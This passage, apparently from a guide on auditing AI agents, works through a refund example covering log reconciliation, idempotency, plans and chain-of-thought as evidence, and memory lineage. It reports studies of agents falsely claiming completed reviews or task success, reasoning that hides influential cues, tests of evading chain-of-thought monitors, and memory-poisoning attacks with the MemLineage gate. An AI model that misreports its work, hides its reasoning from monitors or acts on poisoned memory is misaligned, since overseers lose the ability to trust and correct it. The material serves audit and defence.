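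Judges may do better with narrower questions. Baek and colleagues gave their judge specific yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), and included the arguments of each call. It detected the missing handbook. Human reviewers agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in the Singapore tests and 95.6% in the Korean ones. Agents met most of the criteria, so even a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the humans most of the time. Still, a model can tell from the record whether a call contains an attachment, but often not whether a database ended up in the right state. Advani's judges are also no longer current, and newer ones might score higher.

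### Successful calls and unfinished tasks

An agent's tool calls can run without error and still leave a task unfinished, because a call may retrieve the wrong messages or do only one part of a longer job. *EmailBench* by Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) tested eight configurations on 206 simulated email and calendar tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best pass rate, but it passed only 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls ran without an observed failure.

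The pass rate probably understates what the agents could do, because some tasks needed tools or user data that the test did not provide. Each configuration ran only once, and a language model did part of the grading. The main point still holds despite these faults, because an agent without the right tool can also produce a log full of successful calls.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, locate failures more precisely by using a program to check which facts an agent had established before it acted. They tested ten combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated operations such as issuing refunds. In tasks with one action, agents that completed the required checks before acting succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases for nine of the combinations and in 83% for the tenth. But in 37% to 67% of the runs where an agent attempted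 an action, it made its first attempt before completing the checks.

In tasks with several actions, between 10% and 33% of runs carried out at least one action but failed the workflow as a whole. For example, an agent might refund a duplicate charge but never notify the customer. Every line in that run's log could be marked "success", so an auditor has to compare the log with the full request to find what is missing.

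Some work, such as reading, leaves no trace in an outside system, but claims about it can be checked against the tool record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve recent models to review sets of files. A program then searched the tool results for text from each file and counted the file as opened if it found even one line unique to that file. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything.

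### What robots believe they have done

Simulated robots allow a clean comparison because the simulator holds the true position of every object. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated household robot that had to swap a mug and a cube. Each model then reported whether it had succeeded, and a program checked the report against the simulated world. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 swap runs, although 24.5% had failed. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported successes that had not happened. Claude 4 Sonnet did not, but it completed all 16 of its swaps, so it had no failures to misreport. The DeepSeek model ran in a heavily compressed form, which may have made it perform worse.

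The robot also saved each result to its memory under the label the model gave it, so a failed swap could reappear in a later run as an example of success.

More capable models still have trouble judging completion. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden program to check 675 attempts at simulated robot tasks and never told the agent the result. The best configuration, with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 73.3% of its attempts. Across the configurations, some tasks failed even though the robot had completed the commanded motions. For example, an arm can reach the requested position after dropping the object it was meant to carry.

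An auditor also can't tell from a false report alone what caused it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found simulated robots reporting success before they had made any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task. The opposite error was also common. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs, but in 201 of them it did not report completion and mostly kept moving around.

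### Reconciliation

Reconciliation means matching the agent's records against independent records of the systems it acted on. A record is independent if the agent could not have written it. If the refund tool also marks the order as "refunded" in the shop's database, that field only repeats the agent's own entry. The payment account's transaction history is a better source, and the program that reads it should have its own read-only access.

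The procedure has four steps:

1. **Match by identifier.** Pair each dispatch in the decision record with an operation in the outside system, using a reference number that both hold. Amounts are a poor substitute. As Lin and colleagues point out, finding $49.99 on one charge says nothing about another charge, even if the amounts happen to be equal.
2. **Compare the arguments.** Check the amount, the recipient and the order number in the authorization, the dispatch and the outside system's record.
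3. **Query the outside system.** Read the current state, and list every operation made with the agent's credentials in the period, including any that the log does not mention.
4. **Classify the mismatch.** The four types below call for different responses.

| Mismatch | What the records show | Example with the $200 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized but not executed | An authorization with no matching operation | The payment service never pays |
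| Executed without authorization | An operation with no matching authorization | A script pays the customer without going through the gate |
| Executed differently | A matching pair with different arguments | The service pays $340, or pays another customer |
| Executed twice | Two operations under an authorization for one | The service pays $200 twice |

An auditor who starts from the agent's log will never find an operation that bypassed it. The auditor therefore has to check the log against the outside system's records, and those records against the log. The auditor should then compare the findings with the agent's closing message. An authorized action that never happened is an ordinary fault if the agent reported the failure, but a false success if the agent told the customer the action was done.

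In the refund case, entry 8 of the log holds the payment service's reference number for the second payment, so the program can match that payment directly. The first payment is harder to match because the reply with its reference number never arrived. If the shop's software put its own identifier in each request and the service stored it, the program can use that identifier to match the first payment to entry 5. Otherwise it has to rely on the order number, amount and time, and should mark the match as probable.

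The arguments agree in both pairs, so a program that compared the pairs one at a time would find nothing wrong. It would have to count the payments under entry 4 to find the error, an "executed twice" mismatch with an excess of $200. The log also has a separate dispatch for each payment, so the auditor can rule out the service having paid a single request twice. The retry is at fault, not the supervisor.

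### Preventing the second payment

Reconciliation found the double payment a day late, but an idempotency key would have prevented it. An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. The key that makes a payment idempotent is a unique code, which the sender creates for the intended refund, saves, and includes in every attempt. The payment service stores the code with the result of the first request. If another request arrives with the same code, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

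With a key, the agent's second request would have returned the confirmation of the first payment. The customer would have received $200, and the log would have included the reference number that was missing because of the timeout.

The key only works if it stays the same across attempts. If the agent reads the timeout error and generates a new tool call, and the software gives each new call a new key, the service will treat the second request as a separate refund and pay it. For an authorization that covers one payment, the safest design is to create the key when the supervisor approves and attach it to that approval. The service should also reject a known key that arrives with different arguments, such as $340 instead of $200. Services may delete old keys, so a retry weeks later could still cause a second payment.

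Unlike the single-use approval code described earlier, an idempotency key does not show that anyone approved the payment, because the sender can create one without asking. If the outside system does not support keys, the software should not automatically repeat a payment after a timeout. Lin and colleagues followed this rule in their tests, where the software could retry after connection errors but never repeated an action with outside consequences.

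### Late effects and missing receipts

Checking before retrying can be unreliable because an effect can take time to appear. A refund may need several days to reach a customer's card. A program that checks after one minute might report "authorized but not executed", and an agent relying on that result might issue the refund again. Reconciliation therefore needs a "pending" result, a deadline based on how long the outside system normally takes, and a second check when the deadline passes. Some confirmed effects are also reversed later, as when a bank returns a payment.

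*EmailBench* unintentionally includes an extreme case of delay, because its simulated mailbox recorded the agent's changes separately and kept showing the original messages. An agent that moved an email and then checked would still find it in its old place. In one failed run, an agent sorted the messages, then went back to listing them and created the same three folders again. Singh and colleagues could not determine whether the outdated mailbox or poor planning caused this.

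Many systems return no reference number. An agent that works through a website may get only a "thank you" page. The sender can sometimes write its own identifier into a field that the other system keeps, such as a payment note. Otherwise, a program can compare the record before and after the action, but this is reliable only if nobody else changes the same record. If an employee had refunded the damaged order by hand on the same morning, the account would also show two payments of $200, though the agent might have made only one.

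The effects of some actions can't be queried. A company may have no access to a partner's database, and a simple device may accept a command without reporting whether it obeyed. The accurate entry is then "sent, effect unknown", even if the agent is confident that the action worked. Evidence may still come from someone affected by the action, such as a customer with a bank statement, or from a separate sensor. If such evidence is unlikely and a mistake would be serious, the check has to come before the action.

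## Plans and stated reasons as evidence

Reconciliation can show that the customer received $400, but not why the agent sent the second request. To find out, an auditor will look for the agent's reasoning in the log. A field labeled "reasoning" can hold any of four kinds of record.

A plan sets out goals and steps before the agent acts. Many models also generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, but it isn't a record of the model's internal calculations. An explanation written afterwards is new text that the model generates when someone asks why it acted. Inputs and rules are the messages, tool results and policy versions that the surrounding software saved, and an auditor can check them without relying on anything the agent wrote.

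| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What the agent set out to do at a given time, and where it later departed from that | That the plan guided the steps |
| Intermediate text | What the model wrote before it acted | That the text includes everything that influenced the action |
| Explanation written afterwards | What the agent told the person who asked | What led to the action at the time |
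| Inputs and rules | What information the agent had, and what the rules allowed | Which of the inputs influenced the action |

Explanations written afterwards are the weakest of these. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, points out that a model can give different answers and different explanations for the same input. If an auditor asks the refund agent on Tuesday why it paid twice on Monday, the agent can only interpret the stored records, just as the auditor would.

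### Recording a plan and its changes

A plan is useful as evidence only if the software saves it before the first step and keeps every earlier version. If the agent overwrites its plan after each surprise, the last version will match the agent's actions and the log will show no departures from the plan.

Each version should state the goal, the steps, the assumptions behind them and any alternatives the agent rejected. A new version also needs the reason for the change and the number of the log entry that prompted it. In the refund case, the goal of compensating the customer stayed the same, but the plan might have gone through three versions:

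| Version | Steps | Assumption | Rejected alternative | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 10:02:11 | Refund $340, tell the customer | The whole order is unusable | Send a replacement | First plan |
| 2, at 10:19:40 | Refund $200, tell the customer | The payment service will confirm the payment | None recorded | Supervisor's decision (entry 4) |
| 3, at 10:20:12 | Send the $200 again, tell the customer | The first payment failed | None recorded | Timeout (entry 6) |

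The mistake is in version 3, because entry 6 doesn't support the assumption that the first payment failed. The agent also didn't record any alternatives, such as querying the payment account first.

A program can confirm that entry 6 exists and came before the change, and it can flag any action that matches no step in the current plan. But deciding whether a timeout justifies a second payment requires a rule written for that situation or a person's judgment.

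How much a plan proves also depends on how the software uses it. In some designs, a program releases one step of the plan at a time, so a step outside the plan can't run until the agent files a new version. In others, the plan is only text that the model may follow or ignore, so a match between plan and actions is weaker evidence that the plan guided them. In either case, revising the plan doesn't extend the supervisor's approval to a second payment.

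An agent searching the web may change its next step after every page, and recording each change as a new version of the plan would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule is to require a new version when a change adds an action with outside effects, drops a check or goes beyond what a person approved.

### TRACE: whether the argument supports the action

In *TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), Chang and Chang (2026) propose a record of whether the argument for an action is strong enough to act on. Their main rule is that an agent may not make a lasting change, such as saving a memory or starting a plan, until a record with a verdict exists.

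Each record contains a claim, its type, the evidence, any unstated premises, objections, missing evidence and the verdict. The type sets the standard of proof. For example, someone might argue that schools should fund music lessons to raise math scores, because students who take lessons score higher. The evidence is about P(score | music), the scores of students who happen to take lessons. The conclusion requires P(score | do(music)), the scores students would have if a school gave them lessons. Family income could explain the difference, so the verdicts are to provisionally accept that music students score higher, defer the causal claim and reject the funding argument as stated.

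A second example follows a plan as the evidence changes. In an imagined flood, a planner proposes sending a rescue boat through a short channel. A forecasting model gives the plan a success value of 0.92, but the forecast has a low support score (0.28) and a high score (0.82) for falling outside the conditions the model covers. The verdict is "defer", and the record lists a current view of the channel as the missing evidence.

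A drone then finds debris there. The software adds a revision that rejects the route and keeps the original record, so an auditor can later see both the forecast and why the boat was held before anyone knew about the debris.

A separate program reads the verdict, decides under its own policy whether to hold or clear the plan, and adds that decision to the record. Judging the argument is therefore separate from permitting the action, and a program used where more is at stake can hold an action that another would clear.

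Chang and Chang made up the flood numbers to illustrate the design, and they haven't yet tested whether TRACE improves decisions. They also acknowledge that its checks cover whether the fields are consistent, not whether they are true. A model could fabricate a piece of evidence and pass every check, so an auditor still has to trace each item to a saved input.

In the refund case, a TRACE record for the claim "the first payment failed" would list the timeout as evidence and the state of the payment account as missing, so the verdict should be "defer". An auditor could reach that verdict even if something else had prompted the retry, because the auditor is judging whether the argument holds, not whether it influenced the model.

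### How much reasoning to log

Written reasons cost money to generate and store, and they may contain personal data. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, therefore sets four tiers of logging:

- Tier 0 keeps only basic security logs and relies on human oversight. It is for low-stakes uses and cases where the risk of a data leak outweighs the benefit of an audit.
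- Tier 1 keeps the data sources, prompts, tool calls and outcomes, which is enough to reproduce what happened but not to explain why.
- Tier 2 adds reasons, which the agent should generate and the software should log before each tool call. It also adds confidence scores and alternatives where feasible.
- Tier 3 adds the full context of the decision, tamper-evident storage and live monitoring. It is for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems.

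Even a reason logged before the call may be incomplete or wrong. An auditor could hardly test a Tier 2 reason without the inputs from Tier 1, so it matters that the tiers are cumulative. A company should document the risk analysis behind its choice for each use.

In *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), the agent reasons through a set of company rules before every consequential action. It then proceeds, corrects itself or escalates to a person, and the log records its reasoning. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that the same query can produce different decisions in different runs. Such a log can show that the model wrote about the supervisor rule before recommending a refund. It can't replace entry 2 in the refund log, where a program applied the rule and would return the same result from the same facts.

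### Tests of whether the reasons are the real ones

Researchers often test stated reasoning by planting a cue in the prompt. If the cue changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they arranged the example questions so that the correct answer was always (A), and in another, they suggested an answer. Accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the cue.

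In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

If a model mentions only 25% of the hints it uses, an auditor can infer little from the absence of a mention. Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 of 200 cases, mentions it in 25 of those, and never mentions a hint it didn't use. The model then used the hint in 75 of the 175 cases without a mention, so finding no mention lowers the auditor's estimate of the probability that it used the hint only from 50% to 43%.

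Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The tests for them detect only some problems. First, the model may justify an answer it has already settled on, which researchers can reveal by planting cues. Second, writing the reasoning may help the model compute even though the words don't describe the computation, so researchers alter the text and see whether performance changes. Third, the exact wording may carry hidden content, in which case a paraphrase should make the model perform worse.

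Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models also fall for simple hints less often. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a subtler cue, the user's own opinions, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models about disputed issues, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and put the user's leanings either in the user's message or, with identical wording, in a tool result.

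Let C be the share of answers that took the user's side, and V the share of those in which the reasoning text recorded a decision to do so. The share that took the user's side without recording it is

U = C × (1 − V)

If half the answers took the user's side and the text recorded the decision in 40% of those, U would be 30%. U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for all 15 models when the cue came through a tool. This matters for audits because agents get much of their information through tools.

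Telling models to attribute every piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

The measure probably overstates hidden influence, because each question had two sides and an answer could match the user's opinion by chance and still count. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases where the model took no firm side without the cue, but some chance matches may remain. They also wrote the tool calls, so the models did not choose what to look up.

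Sometimes the text does show why a model departed from its task, but a reader can miss it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts for one set of documents, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation before producing an output that departed from it. This reasoning looks responsible to anyone who doesn't know the instruction, so the log has to keep the two together. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without saying so.

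### Useful evidence or false assurance

Mayne and colleagues make the case for keeping explanations. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other models then predicted what the first model would answer in a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without. If A is the accuracy of these predictions, the gain from the explanation is

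G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

For example, an improvement from 70% to 78% gives 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. Measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the conclusion also held for intermediate reasoning text.

When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, this gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the gain therefore didn't come from the model's knowledge of itself. An explanation seems to help largely because it is a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

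Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predicting model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that a chain of thought is text the model generates after or alongside the real computation, and was never the model's own reasoning. The paper cites a study in which Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had fabricated plausible steps to support a given answer. On this view, a company that files such text as an explanation gives its auditors false assurance.

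Much of the disagreement depends on how much the model needs its written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and other evidence that models can keep writing long after settling on an answer. If so, the written reasoning may be least reliable for easy, routine decisions, such as recommending a refund for a damaged order, which a model could do without writing anything first.

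The skeptical argument applies more strongly to text that looks innocent than to text that looks incriminating. Innocent-looking text is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. But if an agent writes that it will split a refund to avoid the supervisor, an auditor can look for the two smaller payments even though the text is incomplete. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that monitoring reasoning text would probably have caught its agents' 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the monitoring had been running.

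### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Customers often can't log the model's raw reasoning because the provider withholds it or returns only a summary. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding it: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, including governments and accredited researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw reasoning from developers under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment. Such access would not directly help a shop's auditor with a disputed refund.

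FINOS concludes that companies using models with hidden reasoning can't fully reach Tier 3 and should document the limitation. That is sensible, but the record would be incomplete even with the raw reasoning text, because that text often omits what influenced the model.

The log should state whether it holds raw reasoning, a provider's summary or neither. If it holds only a summary, an auditor can't tell whether a fact missing from the summary was also missing from the raw reasoning. The log should also include the provider's request ID, in case the provider has stored the raw reasoning and agrees to release it.

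Even raw chain-of-thought text may become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, meaning that a monitor reading its chain of thought was less able to detect unwanted behavior. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that their main worry was other companies adopting and extending designs that make reasoning harder to read.

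### When the stated reason and the inputs disagree

Suppose the refund agent wrote "the payment account shows no refund, so I will try again", but the log contains no query to that account. If every call has to pass through the gate, the auditor can infer that the agent did not check the account. The auditor can't tell from the log whether it checked if the agent had another route to the account.

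The agent might instead have written "the first payment failed". The log contains the relevant input, but it shows the result as unknown. The auditor can infer that the stated reason doesn't justify the retry, but not that the agent lied. The agent may have misread the timeout, or the text may not describe what led to the retry.

An omission from the stated reasoning supports even fewer conclusions. If a tool result included a note that the customer was a valued client and the reasoning never mentioned it, the auditor can establish only that the note was available. The results from Gema and colleagues give good reason not to treat the omission as proof that the note had no effect.

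An auditor can identify violations of many rules without knowing the agent's real reason for acting. The second refund payment was a violation whatever prompted the retry. The stated reason is still useful for deciding what to fix, such as how the agent handles timeouts.

Some rules depend on the reason for a decision, such as a ban on refusing a loan because of the applicant's sex. If the system's stated reason mentions only income, that doesn't prove it complied. The auditor can run the saved case many times with only the applicant's sex changed and compare the decisions. A consistent difference would show that the system responds to sex in such cases, but sex may still not have decided the original application, because the same model can answer differently from one run to the next. The test requires the complete inputs and the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by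 the time the applicant complains.

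## Tracing what the system remembered

The saved inputs to a decision may include memory entries. These are harder to check than messages, which come with a sender and a date, because a memory entry is often a summary that the agent wrote months earlier from material the auditor has never seen. The auditor has to find out where the entry came from and which actions it influenced.

Suppose that in the refund case, just before the agent recommended $340, the software retrieved this note from the agent's memory: "This customer may be refunded up to $500." The note began as an email in March, in which the customer wrote that someone on the phone had promised refunds of up to $500. The agent stored a summary, "Customer says someone promised refunds up to $500." In June the software had a model merge several summaries into a customer profile, and the model dropped "Customer says". The note now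 looks like a company decision, though nobody at the shop ever approved a $500 limit. It would look the same whether the customer was right about the call, mistaken or lying.

### What to log when memory changes

To write an entry, the software usually uses a model to select what to keep from a conversation, document or tool result. It saves space by summarizing long entries and merging overlapping ones. For retrieval, many systems convert each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then finds the entries closest to the current request and adds them to the prompt. It may later delete an entry or replace it with newer information.

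| Operation | What to log | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The source and its identifier, the writer, the time, the exact text | The March email, the agent, the first summary |
| Summarize or merge | Every source entry and its version, the model and its instructions, the text before and after | The March summary and the others that went into the June profile |
| Replace | The old and new versions, the reason, who or what made the change | None yet |
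| Retrieve | The request, the entries and versions found, their ranking, which of them reached the prompt, the task | The $500 note, at 10:02:10 |
| Delete | Who asked and why, the entry, everything the software derived from it | None yet |

With the first two rows, an auditor can trace the $500 note back to the June merge, the March summary and the email. With the retrieval row, the auditor can trace it forward to every task in which it reached the agent. If an entry has no recorded source, the auditor can't trace it back and can check only whether its text sounds plausible.

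*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang and colleagues) recommends most of these fields. It also recommends that the software label each entry as a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label for what an entry may be used as: evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. That label would have exposed the error in the refund case, where the merge turned the customer's claim, which was evidence, into something that reads like policy.

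Few systems keep such records. According to Ding and colleagues, most memory systems explicitly represent only the content of an entry. They sorted 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the operations each one touches on. Retrieval came up in 269 works and writing in 200, but auditing in only 88, or about 20%. Forgetting came up in 66, and rollback (undoing the consequences of a bad entry) in 27.

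A work can count under several operations, and one counted under audit may only touch on the subject without providing an audit, so these counts don't measure how many systems an auditor could use. Ding and colleagues call the existing audit work shallow, and they describe their collection as a map of the field rather than a complete census. Wang and colleagues found similar gaps in a smaller comparison of seven memory systems. All seven had at least partial support for writing and retrieval, but none had full support for handling conflicting entries or for verifying entries against evidence. Wang and colleagues rated the systems themselves, without an independent second rater.

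### Retrieved, influenced and justified

Under the distinction that Wang and colleagues draw between influencing an action and justifying it, an auditor has to establish three things about the note, each with its own kind of evidence:

- **The entry was retrieved.** The software can log this directly.
- **The entry influenced the action.** This means that without the entry the agent would have acted differently. Influence can determine whether a step happens at all or how it happens, such as the amount of a refund. In most cases an auditor can establish it only by changing the inputs and running the agent again, or by tracking how information flows through the system.
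- **The entry justified the action.** This depends on what the entry says and what the action requires. Someone who has never seen the log can judge it by comparing the two, given a standard fixed in advance.

In the refund case, the agent certainly retrieved the note, but it is unclear whether the note influenced its recommendation. The whole order cost $340, so the agent might have recommended that amount without the note. The note did not justify the recommendation, because a customer's report of a promise is not a decision by the shop. It could justify asking the staff whether anyone made the promise.

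An action can also have a justification that played no part in the agent's choice. If the refund policy allowed $340 for damaged orders but the agent never retrieved it, the amount would be right for reasons unrelated to how the agent chose it.

Derivation is a fourth relation, and it doesn't imply justification either. The $500 note derives from the email but misstates it. A complete set of links would lead the auditor to the email, but somebody would still have to read both texts to find the missing words.

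Even a more detailed log of what the system retrieved from memory does not show whether that information influenced its decision. Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on a procedure for judging justification.

### MemLineage

The lineage of a memory entry is the chain of sources and earlier entries from which the software derived it. Since one entry can have several sources and contribute to several others, the links form a graph. In *Memlineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) use such a graph to decide which remembered information may support sensitive actions.

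Their main concern is memory poisoning, in which someone places misleading text where an agent will read and store it, and the text affects what the agent does in a later session. A digital signature on each entry proves who wrote it, but it helps little once the agent has summarized the text, because the agent is the author of the summary. The $500 note has the same problem even if the customer meant no harm.

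A MemLineage entry for the note would have these fields:

| Field | What it holds | For the $500 note |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, time and a random number used once | Distinguish this entry from all others | Created in June |
| Content | The stored text | "This customer may be refunded up to $500" |
| Writer | A user, an agent, a tool or an external party | The agent |
| Source hash | A code computed from the original data | Computed from the March email |
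| Context hash | A code computed from the prompt at the time of writing | Computed from the merge prompt |
| Parents and weights | Entries that may have contributed, each with a weight from 0 to 1 | The March summary and the others in the merge |
| Trust level | A number from 0 to 3 | 3, by the rule below |
| Signature | Proof of who wrote the entry | The agent's |

Because the entry holds only hashes of the email and the prompt, the shop has to keep the texts as well.

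On the trust scale, higher numbers are worse. Level 0 means trusted and 1 means derived from trusted entries. Level 2 means derived from untrusted entries, and 3 means external material, such as a web page or a stranger's email. A new entry gets its level from its parents:

T(c) = the highest T(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here T is the trust level, c the new entry, w(p, c) the weight of the link from parent p, and τ a threshold that the company sets. The rule ignores links at or below the threshold. The least trusted of the remaining parents determines the new entry's trust level.

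Suppose τ is 0.3. The email has level 3. If the link from the email to the March summary has a weight of 0.9, the summary also gets level 3. If the link from that summary to the June note has a weight of 0.63, the note gets level 3 too. One untrusted parent with a strong link is enough, even though the other summaries in the merge came from the shop's own account records.

Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust passes down a chain of any length, provided that every link is strong, meaning its weight exceeds the threshold. If a parent has level 2 or 3 and its link to a child is strong, the rule gives the child at least the same level, and the same reasoning applies to the child's own children. If a link's weight is at or below the threshold and the child has no strong link to another parent, the rule assigns the child level 0, "trusted". An entry can therefore look safe because the software failed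 to find its source. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this risk and note that a company can make "untrusted" the default instead, which causes more false alarms.

### The gate before sensitive actions

The software marks each memory entry with its trust level when adding it to the prompt. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email, a gate checks those marks instead of relying on the model's account of which entries it used. This is sensible because models' stated reasons often leave things out.

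The gate looks for untrusted entries that the call's arguments refer to. For each important argument, it then applies a rule specifying which sources may set that argument. The gate can allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and have the agent try again. If a trusted source supplies a value for the same argument, the gate can also substitute that value, but the log must then record both the rejected source and the one that replaced it.

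Suppose the shop allowed automatic refunds up to each customer's personal limit, and the agent requested $500 based on the note. The gate would trace the amount to external material and block the call. It would allow the $200 payment in the refund case because that amount came from the supervisor, even though the note was also in the prompt.

Rules for individual arguments allow much more useful work than a blanket ban on untrusted material. Ouyang and Hou tested 13 legitimate requests that mixed trusted and untrusted material. A gate that refused any request with untrusted material blocked all 13. The rules for individual arguments kept out every untrusted value and still allowed nine requests to be completed.

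The gate can miss influence that doesn't appear in the call's arguments. The note contains $500 and the agent recommended $340, so a search for entries that the call mentions might not connect the note to the recommendation. The note could still have made the agent more generous.

### Why longer chains need a lower threshold

If a second model assigns the weights, its scores may fall as the text moves further from the original. Ouyang and Hou illustrate this with a schedule in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight of the one before. The weight of link number K is then

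w_K = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

which gives 0.9 for the first link and about 0.216 for the fifth. They checked whether the "external" label would reach the end of the chain at different thresholds:

| Links in the chain | Weight of the last link | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 | τ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| 2 | 0.630 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Lost |
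| 3 | 0.441 | Survives | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Survives | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The rule compares each link with the threshold separately, so the weakest link, here the last, decides the outcome. With τ at 0.30, the label persists through three links but disappears after five, because 0.216 is below 0.30, and the final entry then counts as trusted. A company that tested only single links could set τ to 0.50 and find no problem until its agents began to summarize their own summaries.

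Raising the threshold makes the system less strict because it ignores more links. For five links under this schedule, any threshold below 0.216 would work, and 0.10 is only the highest tested value that does. Even 0.10 would fail at the eighth link, where the weight is about 0.07. If the shop merged its customer profiles every month, an entry could reach that point within a year. The drawback of a lower threshold is that it reduces trust in more entries because of sources that barely affected them.

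The 70% is an assumption, because a script supplied the weights and nobody measured how a real model's scores change along a chain. Real scores might fall faster, stay level or jump around. A company would have to test its own judge on chains as long as the ones its agents produce.

### How well MemLineage has been tested

In the main experiment, Ouyang and Hou used a deterministic test harness, a program that feeds the system fixed entries and always produces the same result. They tested three kinds of poisoning: entries from an unregistered writer, untrusted entries stored under an accepted writer, and entries that the agent itself derived from untrusted material. Without a defense, all three led to the sensitive action. Signatures alone stopped only the first kind, and MemLineage stopped all three.

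The mechanism worked as designed in three constructed cases. These results don't measure how often it would work against real attackers, and the 1,000 identical reruns show only that the harness is repeatable. The main experiment also gave every link a weight of 1, so it did not test whether the system can tell strong links from weak ones.

Another test closely resembles the refund note case. In the first session the agent summarized a document from an outside vendor, and in the second it retrieved only the summary. When the system relied on signatures alone, it treated the summary as trusted and recorded no parent for it, and the agent sent an email it should not have sent. MemLineage kept the summary's link to the document and blocked the email.

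Ouyang and Hou repeated this test with live models. Without a defense, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the action in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, the action never went through, but the samples are so small that the 95% intervals for these zero rates extend to 16% and 28%, respectively. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action, with or without a defense.

The last test used six banking pairs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. Each pair combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. The attacker succeeded in one of the six without a defense and in none with MemLineage. When Ouyang and Hou configured the agent to trust whatever its tools returned, the attacker succeeded in all six without a defense and still in none with it. But AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, and the trusted payment details came from the benchmark's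 own answers, so the test is better evidence for the gate than for memory tracing. Stopping an attack also doesn't ensure that the user's task gets done. With the trusting agent, a gate that only refused calls left four of the six tasks undone, and one that substituted trusted values left two.

The bookkeeping takes little time. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time taken by any second model that scores the links.

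Ouyang and Hou also looked for cases in which their own system fails. If the software stores a derived entry without naming its source, the system treats the entry as trusted. A stricter setting prevents this by refusing any sensitive action based on a remembered entry with no recorded parent, but it also refused a legitimate reminder that the user had stored directly. The user would have to confirm such a reminder again before the agent could act on it.

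### Four ways to estimate influence

MemLineage can take its weights from three methods, and rerunning the agent is a fourth. Each can also help an auditor estimate how a memory entry affected an action.

| Method | How it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
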